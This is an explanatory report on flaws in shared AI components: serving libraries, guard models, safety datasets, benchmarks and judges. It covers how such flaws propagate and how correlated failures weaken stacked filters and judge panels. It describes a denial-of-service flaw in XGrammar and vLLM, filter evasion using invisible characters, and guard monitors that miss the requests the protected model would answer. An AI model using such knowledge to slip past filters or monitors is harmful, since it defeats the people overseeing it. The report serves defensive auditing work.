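# Flaws in shared AI safety and evaluation components, and how to audit, disclose and fix them

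## What AI developers share, and four ways a flaw travels

An AI product such as a chatbot or coding assistant needs much more than a trained model. It also needs software to load the model and pass requests to it, filters to check inputs and outputs, and tests of the whole system before release. Few developers write all of this themselves. They use libraries, filters, datasets and tests made by other people, and many use the same ones. Sharing these components saves work and often gives a small team better parts than it could build alone. But one mistake in a shared component can affect many products at once, or mislead many companies about how safe or capable their systems are.

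Software engineers call the maker of a component *upstream* and whoever builds on it *downstream*. Most developers are both. A *dependency* is a component that a program loads from elsewhere, and a *transitive* dependency is a dependency of a dependency. The downstream company didn't choose its transitive dependencies, and there are many of them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counted 11,508 packages behind 48 open-source projects that together make up a typical AI system.

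### The parts

A *serving library* loads a trained model and answers users' requests with it. vLLM, an open-source project, is among the most widely used.

A *guard model* checks another model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Meta made one, Llama Guard 4, by taking a version of its general model Llama 4 Scout and fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower task). *AprielGuard* (2025) compares Llama Guard 4 with several other guard models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. That model has no default policy and applies whatever written policy the user supplies, so two companies can both use it and enforce different rules.

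Model files can themselves be dangerous. Pickle, a common Python format for saving objects, lets a file run any code its creator chose when someone loads it. A *model-file scanner* looks for such code. The security company Protect AI uses one open-source scanner, ModelScan, for a database of scan results. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, builds this database into its pages. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that the database held 4 million scans by April 2025.

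A *safety dataset* contains conversations labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Aegis 2.0, which has about 34,000 of them, is used to train and test guard models.

The remaining components are used to evaluate AI systems. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, such as the 731 programming tasks in the first public version of SWE-Bench Pro. A *test harness* is the code that runs a model on a benchmark and collects its answers; lm-eval-harness does this for many benchmarks. A *grader* determines whether an answer counts as correct, and may be an answer key, a set of software tests or another model. HarmBench, which tests whether models go along with harmful requests, uses a grading model that *ExpGuard* (2026) describes as a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on GPT-4's annotations.

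### What counts as a flaw

A *flaw* is any condition that lets a system break a safety, security or measurement requirement, with or without an attacker. This definition closely follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form and defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This report adds measurement because a wrong answer key would otherwise hardly count, although it can do as much damage as a bug. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use. An *incident* is an event in which a flaw does harm, and a flaw may exist for years without causing one.

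### A linked dependency carries the flaw, and later the fix

XGrammar is a library that forces a language model's output into a required format, such as a form with fixed fields. It compiles each format into rules and keeps the result in memory for reuse. Before version 0.1.18, nothing limited the amount of memory this used. Anyone with access could send a stream of tiny requests, each with a new format, until the machine ran out of memory. The GitHub Advisory Database published a notice of the flaw, *xgrammar Vulnerable to Denial of Service (DoS) by abusing unbounded cache* (2025), on 9 April.

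vLLM loaded XGrammar by default. Its servers had thus had the same weakness since version 0.6.5, though the faulty code was in somebody else's project. A second notice, the GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* (2025), followed on 15 April. It gave operators of existing versions no remedy except to keep untrusted people away from the server. Changing the default library would not have been enough on vLLM's older engine, because a user could still ask for XGrammar by name inside a request.

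The fix followed the same path. XGrammar's maintainers added a size limit, then vLLM's maintainers changed their code to use it and released version 0.8.4. Each company running vLLM had to install that version. The time between an upstream fix and its inclusion in a downstream product is called the *upstream patch gap*, and these gaps add up in a chain like this one.

Someone at every link had to act, but each of them could find out that they needed to. A program that loads dependencies has a list of them and their versions. Automatic tools compare such lists with published notices of flaws, raise an alert and often propose the new version.

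### Copied code carries the flaw but not the fix

If a developer copies a file from another project instead of loading the project as a dependency, the program works just as well, but its list of dependencies has no entry for the file. When someone later finds a flaw in the original, the notice lists only the original project and its versions, so automatic tools find no match and raise no alert. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021) notes that people who have the copy are unlikely to hear of the problem. *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017) had already described this difference between dependencies and copies as a finding of earlier research.

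Developers who copy code rarely record where it came from. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) sampled 690,500 copying events across open-source software and found that developers had recorded the origin in 4.3% and the version in 2.0%. For copies of files with known vulnerabilities, the median delay between the upstream fix and a later change to the copy was 640 days, where both could be observed. That figure excludes copies that nobody had changed, so the typical delay is probably longer. PointCloudLibrary carried an unpatched copy of code from the compression library zlib for nearly nine years.

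These numbers are for open-source software in general, but AI projects also copy code. *ShadowMQ*, by the security company Oligo Security, traces a vulnerability in the serving library SGLang to a file that begins "Adapted from vLLM".

Copied code can still get security fixes if someone monitors the original. The mapping library GDAL contains a copy of the image library LibTIFF, and GDAL's maintainers applied one LibTIFF security fix within three days. The fix took at least 61 days to reach the projects that depend on GDAL. Outsiders who submit fixes by hand have had modest success. *VulCoCo* (2025) reports that 400 fixes were proposed for copied vulnerable code in 284 projects, and maintainers had accepted 75 of them.

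### A derived model or dataset may inherit the flaw in a form that is hard to inspect

Developers seldom train a large model from scratch. More often, they fine-tune an existing model, merge the weights (the learned numbers) of several, or use *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Safety datasets also draw on earlier datasets and models. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that Aegis 2.0 takes prompts from older collections such as HH-RLHF and uses responses written by the model Mistral-7B. The training data for the guard model PolyGuard includes machine translations of another safety dataset, WildGuardMix, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). A wrong label in the English original could then reappear in every translation.

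Some inherited flaws are in the model file itself, where a scanner can look for them. Nguyen and colleagues examine a popular text classifier that Protect AI's database lists as able to run hidden code when it is loaded. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format.

Flaws in behavior are harder to find. Cesarano and Monperrus separate artifacts whose behavior a reader can work out from their contents, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones, whose behavior nobody can infer by inspection. In Aegis 2.0, 3,840 of 29,048 examples that people labelled had the majority label "Needs Caution". *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports counting all of these as safe to train a permissive guard model. That choice is reasonable for some products but might be a flaw in a homework helper for children, and a downstream developer who downloads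 only the finished model can't discover the choice by inspecting it.

Nor is it always clear which labels are wrong. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three models from different companies relabel 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets. The three disagreed on 12,327 of them, or 38%, and people had to decide. (Full agreement included the category of harm, so the share in dispute over plain "safe" or "unsafe" may be a good deal smaller.)

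A student model can also inherit traits from its teacher through *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They then have it continue sequences of numbers and fine-tune a student on those numbers alone. The student may then favor cats when asked about animals. Removing examples based on their meaning does not stop harmful traits from passing on this way, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026).

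The practical importance of this effect is uncertain. The same review reports no effect when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute, and notes that a student inherits the trait only sometimes. The concern is most relevant to developers who distill within one family of models.

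Correcting a dataset or model does not fix the models already derived from it. If a dataset's makers change a label today, every model already trained on the old label keeps its weights until someone retrains it. A merged model has several parent models, each of which may need checking.

### A flawed measurement misleads decisions although none of its code runs in the product

A flaw in a benchmark can affect a company's decision about whether to release a model, even though the product contains no part of the benchmark. Suppose the company runs the benchmark through a test harness, a grader marks the answers, and the company compares the score with a threshold. If one of the tests requires a function name that the task never mentions, good solutions fail and the score comes out too low. The company then delays the release or spends a month on the wrong problem. If the tests check too little,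 bad solutions pass and the release goes ahead.

Such defects are common. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) audited 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) warns that even sound tasks may change in difficulty after an audit if they rely on live online services.

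XGrammar's flaw filled up memory and stopped the server, which an operator would have seen on a dashboard. A wrong benchmark score is harder to notice because it looks plausible and the developer usually has no true value to compare it with. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited its own programming benchmark, then graded the same stored programs with the old tests and the corrected ones. Judged by the corrected tests, 170 of the 1,890 original verdicts (9%) were wrong: 83 programs that had passed should have failed, and 87 that had failed should have passed. These errors nearly cancelled out, so correcting them changed the overall pass rate by only four programs, about 0.2 percentage points, and nobody looking only at that rate would have noticed them.

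Shared data can hide an error even more thoroughly. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) notes that developers use WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 both to train and to evaluate guard models. If the training and test examples contain the same systematic labelling mistake, a guard model that has learned the mistake will be marked correct for repeating it.

Breaking a system and misleading its makers can overlap. A guard model that lets too much through breaks a product's safety requirement without raising an error message. Cesarano and Monperrus note more generally that ordinary software tends to fail visibly, while AI systems keep running and return plausible results. But when a filter is bad, users may complain or come to harm in ways that others notice. Developers can compare a bad grader's results only with their own expectations, so finding its mistakes takes a deliberate search, such as regrading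 old answers or having experts read the tasks.

### One filter in 100 products

A hypothetical case helps show what happens after someone finds a flaw. A vendor sells a safety filter that 100 products use. Sixty send their text to a copy the vendor hosts, thirty run a copy on their own servers, and ten ship the filter inside devices.

All three arrangements exist. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* is available in the cloud, on customers' premises and on devices. The on-premises version can run without an internet connection if Microsoft approves the customer's request, and the device version can run in a car. Other filters also differ in where they run. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of filters, used OpenAI's moderation model as a hosted service but ran Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on rented machines.

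Suppose the filter misses harmful requests when the writer puts an invisible character between the letters. All 100 products have the flaw. The vendor learns of it on day 0 and has a fix on day 10.

For the 60 hosted products, the vendor replaces its own copy and the fix takes effect that day. The products' developers don't need to do anything or even know about the fix. They also can't test the new version first, which could be a problem if it blocks legitimate requests.

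Each of the 30 installed copies stays unchanged until its operator hears of the fix, tests it and installs it, which the vendor cannot do for them. Microsoft offers no service guarantee for installed copies of its AI tools because customers control them. For example, 15 operators might update by day 40 and ten more by day 100, while five do nothing all year. An operator that had fine-tuned its copy would have to do so again, because installing the vendor's new weights would overwrite the fine-tuning.

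The fix has the longest path to devices made by the ten manufacturers. The vendor must first adapt it to the smaller model that runs on devices. Microsoft's *Embedded content safety* warns that the output of such models may differ from that of the hosted service, so testing the fix on one does not show that it works on the other. Each manufacturer must then build an update, and each owner must accept it. Suppose half of the devices have the fix by day 100 and the other half still lack it at the end of the year.

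*Exposure time* is how long a deployed system keeps running with a flaw. Counting from day 0 to day 365, and treating half of a product's devices as half a product, the totals are:

| Where the filter runs | Products | When the fix takes effect | Exposure in product-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hosted copy | 60 | Day 10 | 600 |
| Installed copy | 30 | Day 40 for 15, day 100 for 10, not within the year for 5 | 3,425 |
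| Inside devices | 10 | Day 100 for half of the devices, not within the year for the rest | 2,325 |

The hosted group has 60% of the products and about 9% of the exposure. The five operators who never update account for 1,825 product-days, about three times the total for all 60 hosted products. Different dates would change these totals, and counting users instead of products could change them a great deal, since one hosted chatbot may have more users than all ten devices combined. The vendor finished its work for the hosted group on day 10, and everything after that depended on other people.

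## Theory and experiments on components that fail together

All 100 products in the example above had the flaw because they used the same filter. They could instead have used 100 different filters, each with its own flaws. To compare the two arrangements, suppose any filter, shared or not, has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year.

If the 100 separate filters fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance that all of them fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If the products all use one filter, they fail together or not at all, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all fail are both 1%. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when several systems fail together because of a shared cause.

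| Within one year | 100 separate filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failing products | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

The average number of failures per year is the same, but the spread is very different. With separate filters, there are two failures or fewer in more than nine years out of ten. With a shared filter, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100, and 100 failures in the remaining year.

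### Two filters in a row

Companies also put one filter behind another, hoping that the second will catch what the first misses. Suppose that each filter misses a share p of harmful requests, and p is 5%. If the misses are independent, both filters miss p² of the requests, or 0.25%. More generally, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two filters always miss the same requests. At ρ = 0.5 the joint miss rate is about 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent filters. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples it, to 0.7%.

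The second filter receives only the requests that the first one let through. It misses a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the harmful ones, which is 52.5% at p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5. So a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests when tested alone would catch only 47.5% of those that the first filter missed.

It can therefore make sense to choose a worse second filter. If it misses 20% of harmful requests, independently of the first filter, the joint miss rate falls to 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm. Ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1 will all fail once in ten billion cases if they are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 0.1, which is ten times worse than a single method that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods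 against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions would make several methods fail. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives no value for ρ.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Two filters can fail together because they share training data or code, but components built independently may also fail together. The explanation comes from work on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method was meant to copy the success of redundant hardware, where a spare part rarely wears out at the same moment as the original.

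Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the inputs. Take all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. An easy input has a θ near zero. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program. Now pick two programs at random. On any particular input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs, this gives

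P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, two programs both fail with probability greater than p², even though their authors worked in isolation.

Eckhardt and Lee use coins to illustrate how components can fail together. Two similar coins are tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions, chosen at random before each toss. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under the other. Each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because they always face the same condition.

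The effect is much larger when failures are rare. In one worked case, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the hardest inputs, one in 100,000, each cause 10% of programs to fail. A typical program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. The correlation between two programs is only about 0.03, but they fail together roughly 145 times as often as independent programs would. A majority vote needs 17 programs to bring the chance of a wrong result below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

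Voting can even make errors more likely. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a program picked at random has a 40% chance of getting it right, while a majority vote of a large panel will almost certainly get it wrong.

Shared testing may make failures overlap more. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. The same could happen to guard models that different companies tune against the same safety benchmark, because each company would fix the mistakes that the benchmark reveals and leave those it doesn't cover.

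### Isolated programmers, then coding agents

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

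Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, for instance, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe because of rounding. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that could explain these mistakes. One university's teaching couldn't explain them either,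 because programs from both universities shared faults. The students had found the same things difficult, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

This mattered outside the classroom because the Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its flaps and slats, and railway signals around Gothenburg also relied on a pair. The signals turned red if the two railway programs disagreed, but a mistake shared by both programs would not trigger this safeguard.

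The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. It concluded only that calculations that assume independent failures overestimate reliability, and did not reject voting itself. Supporters of N-version programming still objected, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the work.

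Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Of a million inputs, 429 made more than one program fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. This comparison understates how correlated the failures were, because one very bad program raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, about three joint failures were expected and 419 occurred. The most common mistake was again geometrical. The specification asked about the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs used the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

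Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

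A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, that share was below 30%. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

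### Different companies, similar mistakes

Most AI products depend on a language model, so it matters whether models from different companies fail on different things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

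When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer using one to check the other could not have learned from the vendors' names that they shared errors.

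The random baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even people who had never met would agree on them more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the measured agreement, because two models that both give the right answer would count as making the same error. That could explain part of the extra agreement among the most accurate models. Both points make it harder to attribute the overlap to shared data or designs, but the overlap can still be a problem for someone who wants a second opinion.

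Error correlations are even higher in forecasting, but they are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so a good part of this correlation would remain even if the models had nothing in common.

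*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a counterexample. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could be noticeably higher. Still, the contrast with the forecasting result suggests that how independent two companies' models are depends on the task.

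### Judges that share the mistakes they grade

A language model that grades other models' answers is often called a *judge*. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself.

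Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether judges favor similar models in general. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher values mean that the models make more of the same mistakes. They had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key, and used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to find out how accurate the models really were.

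Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The similar models might have been more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between score and similarity fell but remained between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. The smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order.

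The control for accuracy is essential. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of preference for models of the same family, warns that a simple difference in scores can reflect both bias and real differences in answer quality.

An evaluation team might respond by asking several judges and taking a vote. How much this helps again depends on ρ. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

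k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judging models, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ, here about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independence would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5. Even when all ten agree, a developer has three or four opinions' worth of evidence.

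Choosing judges from different companies has done little to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that these errors can't be explained simply by model family, prompt style or the random seed used in training. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not restore independence when all the judges received the same prompt. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which used human votes as the standard, a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

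The average correlation can also hide the worst cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on 3.3% of the items. A standard statistical model, given the measured correlation of 0.46 between pairs, predicted 0.11%, about a thirtieth of that. The gap remained when the pool included only one model per company. A few items evidently defeat everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and an average taken over pairs doesn't reveal them. (Some of these may be items with a wrong key, which would defeat everyone too.)

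### Guard models that let the same requests through

Safety filters have had much less of this kind of testing. The most useful comparison, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), covers seven monitors: four guard models that read the text of a request, and three detectors that read the internal activity of the model they protect. Karne set each monitor to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages and tested them on 344 harmful requests that the protected model sometimes answered.

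Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent. The excess was small, at most 13% above the expected number. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 163 requests, compared with the 149 expected if their misses were independent.

Stacking the monitors nevertheless achieved almost nothing, mainly because of false alarms. Two monitors that can each block a message raise more false alarms than one, so Karne had to make both less sensitive to keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%. At that setting, no pair beat the best single monitor, which let through 153 requests. If the monitors' errors had been completely independent, the improvement would have been only four requests. All seven monitors together let through 184. Averaging two monitors' scores, instead of blocking whenever either objected, beat the best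 single monitor for one of the 21 pairs.

A company that can tolerate more false alarms will see a larger benefit, but it should compare the stack with a single monitor at the same false-alarm rate. With each monitor at its original setting, the best pair let through 108 requests and raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless messages. At the same false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116.

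The more worrying overlap is between the monitors and the model behind them. Every monitor flagged requests the model would have refused more often than requests it would have answered. In the part of the test where the model answered most, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. The rates for gpt-oss-safeguard were much closer, at 63% and 55%. A developer who measures a guard model's miss rate on all harmful requests will therefore underestimate it for those the model would answer, which are the ones that matter. Karne traces the problem to a cue that the model and the monitors both treat as a sign of harm, which makes it a common-mode failure even though the system's parts have different makers.

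Before buying a second filter, a developer can check whether it tends to miss the same harmful requests as the first by running both on the same set and comparing the share that both miss with the product of their separate miss rates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that the number of providers or model families may overstate real diversity, so counting them is not a substitute for this calculation. Outsiders can do the calculation only if they have results for every item, which Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish alongside total scores.

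### The case against monoculture, and the reply

Critics of shared components often call the result a *monoculture*, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Their basic worry, illustrated by the table at the start of this section, is that sharing replaces scattered failures with a small chance that everything fails at once.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that moving everyone to the same algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions, even without an unexpected failure and even when that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one company using it alone. Suppose two companies hire from the same pool of applicants. If both use the same ranking, an error that pushes a good applicant down the list at the first company does the same at the second. If the second company uses a separate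 ranking, that applicant gets another chance.

Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether the same people get bad outcomes everywhere when decision-makers share components. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed results, and the method of adaptation made a significant difference, so two products built on the same model don't necessarily fail in the same way.

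Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer picked a language model at random from a set of 20 to rank applicants, about 20% got no interview. Some of this difference would remain even if the rankings were good, because the employers were filling the same job and good rankings would also agree about who was unsuited to it.

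*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the analogy with farming and doubts that monoculture raises the risk of someone being shut out everywhere. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that applicants may gain on average, because employers hire about as many people with or without monoculture, and applicants who get several offers have more choice.

For software and safety filters, the main reply is that shared components are easier to maintain. More people examine a popular component, its users can pool what they spend on audits, and one repair serves everyone. In Karne's study, retraining the guard model Qwen3Guard raised the share of answered harmful requests that it caught from 24% to 89%. If 100 products use that guard, its maker can do this work once, whereas 100 different guards with the same weakness would need 100 separate repairs, some of which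 their makers would never start.

These advantages are not automatic. XGrammar's memory flaw remained in vLLM through many versions, even though vLLM has many users. Attackers have more reason to study a component that protects 100 products than one that protects a single product, and a bad update can reach every user as quickly as a good one. Copied code has the drawbacks of both arrangements, because the copies share the flaw but each must be repaired separately.

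Whether sharing a filter is safer depends first on how harm grows with the number of failures. Suppose someone seeking dangerous instructions can try all 100 products and needs only one to fail. That person's chance of success in a given year is 63% with separate filters and 1% with a shared one. Sharing is much safer in this case, even if the shared filter is no better than the others.

Now suppose failures are worse when they happen together, for example because customers have no working product to switch to. If the damage rises with the square of the number of failing products, the expected damage is about 2 units a year with separate filters and 100 with a shared one. To bring the shared filter's expected damage down to that of separate filters, extra scrutiny would have to make it about 50 times more reliable, cutting its yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.02%. If the damage instead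 rises in proportion to the number of failures, any improvement in reliability is enough to make sharing better. Where components back one another up, as two filters in a row do, using the same one twice adds no protection.

The experiments on correlated errors weaken the case for variety as well as the case for sharing. Every figure above for separate filters assumed that the filters fail independently. If separately built components fail on the same hard inputs, a company that uses its own loses the benefit of a shared fix and gets only part of the protection those figures imply.

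How much protection a different component gives depends on the kind of flaw. Roughly half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment occurred in only one program, and using a different program gives full protection against those. XGrammar's unlimited memory use was this kind of flaw. A developer could have avoided it by using a different library, after checking that library's list of dependencies to make sure it didn't load XGrammar itself. But a second guard model may well miss the same requests as the first, and a developer can't find that out from a list of dependencies.

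## How widely flawed components are reused

The filter in the earlier example had exactly 100 users. For real components, the number is harder to find because only some kinds of reuse leave a public record. Reuse of libraries leaves the best record, because open-source programs list the packages they load and researchers can follow those lists from one package to the next.

Cesarano and Monperrus did this for their 48 projects. They divided an AI system into roles, such as collecting data, training models and answering requests, and asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each role. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The 48 projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, and including those packages' own dependencies, at every level, gives the total of 11,508 mentioned earlier. The projects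 contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

About 51 million of the 82.6 million chosen lines belong to general infrastructure, such as tools for running and monitoring servers, so much of this exposure isn't specific to AI. The total is only a rough guide to any real system. It could be too low because it omits graphics drivers and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, or too high because a given company may run far fewer than 48 projects. It also doesn't measure how many flaws the code contains.

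### A few packages with thousands of dependents

*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) counted how many packages depend directly on each of 13,486 packages that developers use for work with language models, drawn from the main public collections of Python and JavaScript packages. About 99.3% had fewer than five direct dependents, but the package for calling OpenAI's models had 1,891, and Transformers, a library for loading and running models, had 1,043.

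Hu and colleagues then traced 180 known vulnerabilities through this network. A vulnerability affected an average of 8 packages directly and 142 at the next level. The medians were only 3 and 5, so a few vulnerabilities in very popular packages account for most of the reach. (A package can also depend on a library without ever calling the faulty part of it.)

Many open-source language models depend on package versions with known vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 such models. Just over half had a file listing their dependencies, and about three quarters of those files included at least one vulnerable version. Keeping these lists up to date would not solve the whole problem, because half of the vulnerabilities in packages that the models use went unpublished for more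 than 56 months. The corresponding figure for Python packages in general was 39 months.

Some of those repositories may contain research code that no attacker can reach. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) measures exposure more directly. It collected 529 vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects and found 63,243 publicly deployed applications with remotely exploitable flaws.

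Coding assistants may be making dependencies more uniform. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow. When the models specified library versions, 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, included at least one version with a known vulnerability. All ten models favored the same small set of risky versions. Two developers who have never shared code could therefore end up with the same flaw because their assistants recommended the same vulnerable version.

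### Models and tools that no package list includes

A program usually loads a model by name, using one line of code, and downloads the model when it runs. Package managers don't record the download, so a tool that checks only a program's list of packages will miss the model.

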